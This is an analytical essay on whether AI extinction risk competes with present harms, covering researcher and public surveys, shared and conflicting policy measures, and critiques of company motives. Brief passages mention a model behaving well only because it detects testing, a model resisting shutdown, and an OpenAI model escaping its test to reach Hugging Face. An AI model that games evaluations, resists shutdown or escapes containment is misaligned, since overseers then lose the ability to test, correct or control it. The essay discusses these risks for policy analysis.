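Two large surveys of AI researchers used different questions, so their results can both be true of the same people, even though they seem to support opposite displacement arguments. In one survey, only about 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In the other, at least half put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 percent or more.

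### What worries researchers most

The 3 percent figure comes from O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The team, at University College London (UCL), listed people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. In June and July 2024 it invited 99,516 of them to take a survey and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, and put some in two or three.

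Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Alignment and control had 4.0 percent and existential risk 3.4, but bias had only 4.5, privacy 4.0 and fraud 0.9. Each respondent gave one answer and there were 51 categories, so almost every risk looks like a minority concern. Anyone who cites the survey to show that researchers care little about extinction could also cite it to show that they care little about bias or fraud.

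O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already cause clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their results don't establish this, because they never asked which risks deserve money or research. Their question about government funding covered areas of use such as healthcare, education and the military. One of the colleagues is Jack Stilgoe, from whom Ball took the smokescreen argument.

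### How likely researchers think extinction is

The 5 percent figure comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 their group, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Each person answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment."

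| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. The same gap appeared in the 2022 survey. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affects the estimates.

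About half of the researchers also rated how much concern 11 other scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79 percent for manipulation of public opinion and 73 percent for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The researchers who gave extinction a median of 5 percent were worried about much the same things as the people in the UCL survey. Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating could mean that a scenario is especially likely, bad or both.

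### Worry, probability and priority

A researcher might see a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually cause extinction and be certain that criminals will use it for fraud next year. Asked for their biggest worry, they might well name fraud. If every researcher gave these answers, the UCL team would have found nobody most worried about extinction, and AI Impacts would still have found a median of 5 percent. Someone else might put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and still name it as their biggest worry, because nothing would be worse.

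Spending priorities are a separate question because they depend on the value of additional work. In the AI Impacts survey, 54 percent called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. About 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, though not necessarily research on extinction. The survey defined safety research as anything mainly aimed at reducing AI's risks, and one version of the question listed work on bias as an example.

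Voters make the same distinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Of these, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. They may think politicians can't do anything about it, or they may not have meant their first answer very seriously.

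### Criticisms of the two surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey's framing. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided those researchers are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes similar complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, partly because some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

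These are good reasons not to treat 5 percent as a measurement of the risk, but they matter less if the figure is only evidence of what researchers believe. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it mainly on that ground in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false.

A separate study that Grace and colleagues cite raises a harder problem. College graduates who saw the odds of some rare events, such as dying by lightning, before estimating existential risk from AI gave estimates nearly a million times lower. The same drop would turn 5 percent into roughly 1 in 20 million, and the present harm would then come first in the worked example above. Grace replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would be more likely to enter 0 or 1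 percent than 5. That is a fair answer, but giving AI researchers the same examples would be an easy way to test it.

About 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took its survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent for theirs, counting everyone who started it, while Grace puts it at 4 percent, counting only the responses they analysed. AI Impacts offered $50 and described its topic vaguely, so that people with strong views about extinction would not be especially likely to join. O'Donovan's team offered no payment and accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

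Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5 percent, so committed campaigners can't have produced the result. But many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject.

Survey results also depend on who is invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40 to 60 percent range to a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The distraction argument can also affect who takes part. AI Impacts asked people who declined its 2024 survey why they had done so, and two of the 12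 who replied wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the UCL team, writes that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story" (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The team had four categories separate from existential risk: "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment". In the example under "safety", a researcher says that human-level AI is approaching and that people aren't ready for it. The example under "disempowerment" describes an outcome that AI Impacts put in the same question as extinction. These four categories and existential risk add up to 12 percent. Because one answer could count in several categories, the share of answers in at least one of the five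 is somewhere between 4 and 12 percent.

Merging categories also helps the other side. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so concerns about how people use AI still rank well ahead. But few respondents said what misuse they had in mind. Some may have meant spam, and others may have been worried about a catastrophe too, such as an engineered pandemic.

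The AI Impacts survey question lumps different outcomes together. Grace concedes that many respondents may have been thinking of something other than literal extinction, so a headline about a "5 percent chance of extinction" can be misleading.

Both surveys are too old to show what researchers think in December 2026. In 2022, AI Impacts' respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date moved up to 2047, but the median probability of extinction stayed at 5 percent, which suggests views on risk change more slowly than views on timing. But in the UCL survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were much more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5 percent compared with 1 percent), so rapid progress since 2024 may have changed the answers. Grace ran the AI Impacts survey again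 in 2024 but had not yet published the results when she wrote the FAQ.

### Experts who rated many risks

Saeri and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a common scale for 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes new measures. The last column comes from a separate question, in which each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most.

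| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with "pragmatic" measures | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Below 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% | Below 21.6% |

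"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

The severity scores are so close that the order means very little. The order also changes with the question. Environmental harm isn't in the top five, but the experts put its chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures at 12 percent, tied for the highest. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' main concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that these two rankings may differ because experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their main concerns from the whole list, or because the severity scale missed something they cared about.

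The list doesn't support either side of the distraction argument. False information is a present harm, weapons and cyberattacks are partly present harms, and people in both AI ethics and AI safety worry about power centralisation. A loss of more than $100 billion counts as a "catastrophe" here, so the term isn't limited to extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in May and June 2026 about more precisely defined events. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent.

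The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. The experts expected rapid progress to worsen cybercrime, an ordinary harm that already exists, with losses reported to the FBI reaching $70 billion in 2031 instead of $46 billion. So someone who comes to believe that AI is advancing quickly has reason to worry more about both, though the chance of catastrophe rises by a much larger factor.

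The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. The forecasting panel's experts gave at most a one in four chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone at nearly one in four. Their estimates may be higher partly because Saeri and colleagues counted slow damage and harms to democracy or privacy, and partly because they reported means, which a few very high answers can raise. They also acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be unusually worried about them.

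### Polls of the public

The public's top worry changes with the list that a pollster offers. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs…* reports that job loss was the most common fear among the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025. According to Coinlive, 64 percent feared job loss, 56 percent depending on AI to think, and 52 percent misinformation. In a Fox News poll, voters judged AI's effect on one part of life at a time. The largest share, 63 percent, thought AI hurts privacy, while 56 percent thought it hurts job creation (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

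In a Politico poll that listed worries about data centres as well as jobs, higher electricity costs came first with 29 percent, followed by blackouts with 24 and job loss with 21, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In Travis M.'s *What’s scaring people about AI?*, participants rated 16 concerns, and the top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. A writer could cite one poll to call jobs the public's real concern, and another to say the same of privacy, electricity bills or misinformation.

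The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll comes closest to a displacement argument, because respondents had to choose between human misuse of AI and autonomous agents. But misuse can be catastrophic too, so the majority who chose it weren't necessarily putting present harms first. A forced choice also doesn't show how many people have no preference. In a Pew survey that Roser discusses, which offered a middle option between being more concerned and more excited about AI, 37 percent chose it.

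AI as a whole now ranks high among Americans' fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 Chapman University survey, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism. Politicians have good reason to pay attention to such results, because voters are entitled to a say in what their government works on, but the results aren't evidence that AI will do more damage than climate change.

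### What a better survey would ask

No survey can show that a risk is unreal, because that depends on evidence about the risk itself. A survey could be more useful for testing the claim that one risk should take priority over another. Researchers would have to ask the same experts about both risks, using the same period and definition of harm, and then ask how much good another $10 million would do against each. To test whether dealing with the favoured risk would also deal with the dismissed one, they could ask how much of the dismissed risk would remain if governments did this.

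Testing for crowding out requires an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, but with a limited budget instead of separate ratings. Each participant could divide an imaginary $100 million between preventing extinction, reducing bias in AI, and a cause unrelated to AI, such as malaria. Beforehand, a third of them would read about extinction, a third about bias, and a third nothing. If those who read about extinction gave less to reducing bias than those who read nothing, that would support the distraction argument. If they gave less to malaria instead, reading about extinction would not have reduced funding for work on bias. The group that read about bias would test the reverse complaint, that talk of present harms takes money from preventing extinction. Grant-makers and legislators' staff would make better participants than the general public, because they divide real budgets.

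## When do the same measures serve both risks, and when do they conflict?

Ranking two risks matters only when reducing one hinders efforts to reduce the other. If a single law would make court software fairer and an AI takeover less likely, legislators can pass it without deciding which problem is worse. Several scholars have argued, for different reasons, that AI ethics and AI safety have more to gain from each other than their disputes suggest.

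### Proposals for treating near and distant risks together

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split between the two camps a mistake. One of their reasons is path dependence, meaning that early decisions about a technology limit later choices. Anyone worried about the distant future therefore has reason to care about the research, policies and collaborations that people are setting up now. Those who work on present problems could also use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Price quotes the point about path dependence to support regulating both kinds of risk together.

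Path dependence means that today's decisions will matter later, but a decision that works for today's problem could still be wrong for a later one. For example, a regulator staffed only with statisticians to check hiring software may be poorly equipped to examine a system that can design pathogens. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) are more optimistic in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, arguing that once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to cover new threats instead of starting from nothing.

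The labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use them to cover four different things:

- capabilities: whether the AI in question exists now or would be much more advanced
- impacts: whether its effects are immediate or far in the future
- certainty: whether people understand the problem well or are speculating
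- extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a problem can be "near" on one and "long" on another. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench inequality for generations. People who classify every problem as either near-term or long-term are likely to overlook problems like this.

The labels also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence wasn't coming soon. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence but whose case didn't depend on its coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, their actual disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now. Clearer terms would have helped them, but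 wouldn't help a funder choose between a certain harm and an extreme one. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that this tension may be central to the division between the communities.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, borrow from corporate risk management, which routinely handles everyday hazards and unlikely disasters at the same time. They imagine a chemical company that faces spills now and a long-term threat to its whole carbon-intensive business. A competent board would act on both, in proportion to each, and make sure the two responses were compatible. It could also recognise a risk without spending much on it, because companies can choose to tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it or stop the activity that causes it. Someone could therefore accept that AI might cause extinction and decide to tolerate that risk for now.

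The chemical company analogy is a useful reply to anyone who thinks that acknowledging a risk means giving it priority. It is weaker on money and authority, because one board controls the company's whole budget and nobody has that control over society's response to AI. It is also hard to respond in proportion to a risk when people disagree about its size by a factor of a thousand. Sætra and Danaher allow that it might even be right to suppress some concerns if attention is scarce, but they want the two sides to argue about whether it is.

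Agreement in principle is easier to find than agreement on specific measures. AlgorithmWatch works mainly on present and near-future problems, but its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that it takes long-term risks seriously. The organisation objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models urgently need governing. Many people in AI safety could agree with this position and still disagree with AlgorithmWatch about what a law should contain.

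### Catastrophe by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) connects the risks more ambitiously. Most accounts of AI existential risk describe what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. In accumulative risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

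Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that doesn't depend on a superintelligence. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have given hackers millions of ways in. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and already unstable financial markets crash. People who no longer trust their governments or one another riot instead of cooperating. Countries are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

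Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. But the world recovered from Covid-19, so the pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread everywhere than that its damage can be permanent. Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, by proposing that monitors look for early signs that society is nearing a critical threshold. The paper leaves the thresholds to later work, and without them a monitor couldn't tell a bad year from an approaching collapse.

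If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the work on fraud, surveillance and lost jobs is also work on existential risk, so it makes less sense to treat the two as competing. This doesn't make every present harm existential, because Kasirzadeh chose harms that could damage whole systems and says that not all social risks could. Nor does it make the sufficiency argument sound, because a society with healthy institutions might still lose control of a superintelligence.

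The two kinds of existential risk also call for different kinds of governance. Kasirzadeh suggests central control for decisive risk, with international monitoring of advanced AI modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, many bodies would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh would combine the two approaches in tiers. This may work, but central control over AI would give whoever holds it a great deal of power and probably require more surveillance. Surveillance and distrust of government are among the harms that contribute to accumulative risk.

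### Do shared measures work for both?

Tokson and colleagues, who are law professors, go furthest in denying a conflict, seeing little reason to think that addressing one kind of AI risk will get in the way of addressing another. Their best example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers looking for toxic answers also learn how the model acts in unfamiliar situations, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Other measures often said to serve both risks need a closer look.

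*Independent audits* have support on both sides. Sætra and Danaher cite Stix and Maas's suggestion that the two camps could cooperate on algorithm audits and a ban on military uses of AI, even if they agreed on little else. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan list audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground, but add that the federal government has not yet taken concrete action on them.

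A law that gives auditors access to AI systems would help address both risks, but the audits would have little in common. An auditor looking for bias in court software needs records of what happened to defendants from different groups. An auditor checking whether a new model could help build a weapon or resist being shut down needs access to the model, preferably before release, and expertise in biology or computer security. A capable model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, which isn't a worry with a program that scores defendants.

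*Incident reporting* could help with both risks, but a scheme that covered only events in which an AI system seriously injured someone would help with neither. Bias would rarely qualify, because it usually appears as a pattern across thousands of decisions that each look ordinary. Near misses wouldn't qualify either. When OpenAI's model escaped its test and reached Hugging Face, the episode mattered mainly for what it suggested about worse failures. A useful scheme would have to collect statistics on ordinary decisions as well as reports of failures that hurt nobody.

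*Liability*, according to Tokson and colleagues, encourages companies to test their products carefully. It works best for something like a self-driving car crash, where the victim knows who caused the injury and the company can afford to pay. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software was responsible. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit reflects at most 1 percent of that damage, and after an extinction nobody could sue at all. Compulsory insurance, or fines for carelessness imposed before any harm occurs, could partly make up for these limits.

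*Interpretability* research aims to explain why an AI system produces its outputs. Kasirzadeh cites it as a case of methods carrying over from social risks to existential ones, since researchers moved from building models that people can understand to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network are doing. But the two risks call for different explanations. A defendant needs a reason that a lawyer can challenge in court, such as a wrongly recorded conviction, while a laboratory needs to know whether a model is concealing something. Research on concealment might eventually help defendants, but a court could get its explanation sooner by using a simpler program.

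*Whistleblower protection* is probably more valuable against loss of control than against bias, because employees may be the only people who know how an unreleased model behaves. Outsiders can often discover bias in software already in use, as ProPublica's reporters did, although insiders could tell them where to look. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so they may not cover an employee who thinks a laboratory can't control its next model but doesn't know of any law it has broken.

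### Where remedies conflict

Open-weight models are a harder case. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights spreads power over AI beyond a few companies and lets outside researchers look for bias. It also makes the model available to criminals and terrorists, and the developer can't take it back.

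Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws on immediate harms might deter open-source development, which they count as a benefit because such development is hard to regulate. Kapoor and Narayanan would see it as a harm. They argue that restrictions fall on the people who build useful tools instead of those who misuse them, and that serious enforcement would require governments to license models and limit access even to those that companies keep on their own servers. They compare this to the US government's past attempts to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

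This dispute is partly about how long restrictions can delay public access to frontier capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate a few months at most, though they accept that even a short delay could help defenders prepare. If a restriction could keep a model capable of designing a pandemic out of circulation for five years, the case for it would be much stronger. A government can also lift a restriction, whereas nobody can recall published weights. But restricting access could have irreversible effects too, because a company or state that gained sole control of the best AI might never give it up.

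Thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, seem to pose a similar conflict, but one that is easier to resolve. California's vetoed bill had such a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is, but it doesn't measure fairness. Software that scores defendants can be little more than a questionnaire with weighted answers, which would fall far below the threshold. A small model specialised in biology might also fall below it and still be dangerous.

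A compute threshold harms the effort against bias only if legislators adopt it in place of rules based on where people use AI systems. Legislators can adopt both, as they did in the AI Act. Sætra and Danaher consider rules based on use sensible for critical infrastructure but too crude to cover every AI risk.

Enforcing both sets of rules takes staff. Suppose a regulator has 20 auditors. If checking one piece of court or hiring software takes one month of an auditor's time and checking a frontier model takes 30, each frontier audit takes the place of 30 smaller ones. These figures are invented, but a regulator with a fixed staff has to make some tradeoff of this kind. The tradeoff may be less direct in practice, since a statistician can't easily take over a biosecurity expert's work, and the regulator would then have to choose which of them to hire. Tokson and colleagues would respond that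 the fear of catastrophe brings money and political support for regulation in general. If it brought enough to hire another 20 auditors, work on bias could grow even if half of the new auditors worked only on frontier models.

Amazon's hiring algorithm downgraded women because it had learned from records in which the company mostly hired men. Correcting such training data can make hiring fairer, and it makes an AI takeover neither more nor less likely. Someone worried about takeover therefore has no reason to oppose it unless it takes money or researchers away from work on controlling AI.

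### Resilience, and what it can't undo

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a broader set of defences. They chart views of AI by how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the institutions and habits that slow its effects. Many AI executives are high on the first and low on the second. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the same is true of some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower progress in AI as the main route to safety. Others do the reverse and treat existing institutions as fixed. The "missing" quadrant is for people who take both seriously, and according to the essay there are too few of them.

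Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences that would still work if an attacker had a dangerous model. Alignment is one part of their plan, but they call resilience the most neglected part and say it must become central. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. It says governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

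The case for protecting infrastructure is getting stronger. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A power company that can run its grid by hand when its AI fails is safer from ordinary faults, criminals and the kind of attack that sets off the collapse Kasirzadeh describes.

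Resilience does less for some present harms. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples are mostly about computer security and biological attacks, so they link everyday crime to catastrophic misuse more than they link bias to AI takeover. A defendant whom software has wrongly scored needs a way to appeal, which the essay doesn't discuss. Resilience also requires many agencies and companies to coordinate, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the American government does badly.

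The main difficulty is that people can't recover from extinction, or from a superintelligence that has taken permanent control. This objection applies much less to prevention than to recovery. Screening DNA orders could stop a pandemic before it starts, and a society that repairs small damage as it occurs is protected against accumulative risk almost by definition.

The objection is much stronger when the risk is a decisive takeover. Kapoor and Narayanan reason from the history of computer security, in which defenders used the same tools as attackers and often had better access to the systems they were protecting. That reasoning assumes the tools do what defenders ask. If the AI that checks a power grid for flaws is the threat, using it more widely could make the grid less safe. Resilience is therefore a poor substitute for research on control, though it could still give defenders more time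 by making any single failure less damaging.

### A rule for spotting a real trade-off

Two risks compete in a particular decision when the better choice for one risk would make the other worse than it would otherwise have been. The measure itself can have this effect, as when publishing a model's weights spreads power but also enables misuse. A measure can also use time or resources that could have gone to reducing the other risk, as when an auditor spends a month on one system instead of another. Anyone who claims a trade-off should be able to name the decision, who makes it, and how the other risk would get worse.

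It makes sense to rank the risks only after checking whether a modest change would remove the trade-off between them. Adding rules about use to a compute threshold would do this, and hiring more auditors might. No such change is available when publishing a model's weights would help both independent researchers and people trying to build a biological weapon. The developer has to either publish the weights or withhold them, and that decision depends on the size and likelihood of each harm.

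## When do the motives of those who raise a risk count against it?

Most people have to rely on experts to judge how likely an AI catastrophe is, and many of those experts work for companies that sell AI. Critics say these companies warn of extinction to sell products, attract investors or shape regulation. In May 2026 the BBC ran a report on why AI companies want people to be afraid of them. In it, Emily Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bender thinks they distract people from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

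### Fear as advertising

The simplest version of the charge is that companies don't mean what they say. When the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms of existing AI, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes both Baker and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thought the signatories were bluffing, like someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight, though he added that most of them meant well.

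In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe their warnings. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds hype and feeds on it. Seymour argues that the danger becomes a reason to build the technology, because worse people will build it if conscientious people don't, and that fear therefore brings money into AI. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) adds that companies asking for enormous investments need a technology powerful enough to justify them, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. Bender has joked that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", as Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports.

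The charge that commercial interests shape warnings about AI is harder to answer when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Investors may prefer founders who think their product will transform the world, and reporters may prefer researchers with frightening predictions. The best-known people in the industry would then sincerely hold beliefs that are good for business, so proving their sincerity wouldn't answer the charge.

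In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article for Prospect, Ball makes the broader complaint that the industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and the public's deference to supposed geniuses. Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and thinks the journalists assumed that people who build a technology know best. The criticism is fair, because skill at training models doesn't make someone an expert on how those models will affect society.

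But the industry didn't invent the story. Ball's own examples include Stephen Hawking, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose non-profit research institute wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. Seymour notes that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, so the fear came before the company's products.

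### Discounting a witness

Motives matter when listeners have only someone's word to go on. Hubinger published no calculation behind the 10 percent estimate, so anyone who adopts it is trusting Hubinger's judgement and can reasonably ask what might have influenced it. Listeners should be even more careful when a company calls an unreleased model dangerously powerful but lets nobody else test it, a claim that Bender's word "unsubstantiated" fits well.

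How far to discount a warning depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose someone starts with a 2 percent estimate of some disaster, or odds of 1 to 49. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies those odds by the chance of a warning if the danger is real divided by the chance of one if it isn't. The results below use invented figures.

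| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | The 2 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 15.5% |
| A company that gains something | 90% | 60% | 3% |
| A company that would warn either way | 90% | 90% | 2% |

In the last row, the warning provides no evidence, so the estimate stays at 2 percent. A motive can cancel the effect of someone's testimony, but it can't lower the estimate below what it would have been if that person had said nothing.

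An argument that listeners can check for themselves doesn't depend on the speaker in this way. Seymour makes one against the fear of AI takeover. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who fear takeover call a regular pattern in its outputs a goal, then treat that goal as a real cause of further behaviour. This argument would be just as good if Anthropic's chief executive made it. An opponent could reply that a system which regularly resists being switched off is dangerous whether or not the pattern counts as a goal, and that reply doesn't depend on who makes it either.

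Ball argues that the real objection to the warnings is how they are framed, not the probabilities they give. The framing may explain why the public hears so much about extinction, but it has no bearing on whether extinction will happen.

### What companies would do if fear were marketing

The charge that companies use fear to win investors is also a claim about how they behave, so people can partly test it. If it is true, we would expect companies to emphasize the fear to investors and to oppose laws that take the warnings seriously. We would also expect the warnings to come rarely from people who lose by giving them.

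Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is a useful test of the claim that AI companies raise fears to impress investors, because investors were its readers. The company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risks fill 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and the 93 pages cover staff leaving as well as AI going rogue.

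But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its filing and plays down the danger "quite a lot", apparently to sound like a normal company (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company that expected fear to sell shares probably wouldn't do that. Seymour's version fits better, because the founders' letter says they started Anthropic in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Ortutay points out that the company presents even the share sale as a step towards reducing those dangers.

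The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus did not deter investors. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price ended its first day of trading 17 percent higher, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). This doesn't show that the warnings attracted anyone, since buyers could also see the company's revenue. It also doesn't show that investors thought extinction unlikely, because someone who expects to die along with everyone else gains nothing by investing in a different company.

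The timing looks worse for the companies. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within the same fortnight in June 2026, both companies called for a global slowdown in AI development, released new flagship models and filed for share sales. A company gives up nothing by calling for a global slowdown until everyone agrees to it. However, a company that feared a race might behave in the same way, because slowing down alone could put a less careful rival in front. These events therefore do little to show whether the companies' warnings are sincere or self-interested.

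### Lobbying on catastrophic risk

Companies' lobbying is more revealing, because laws can cost them money. SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against mass harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement the year before. OpenAI's opposition is what one would expect from a company that wanted the publicity of a warning without the rules. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. That could be sincere, but it was also convenient when Congress was passing no such rules.

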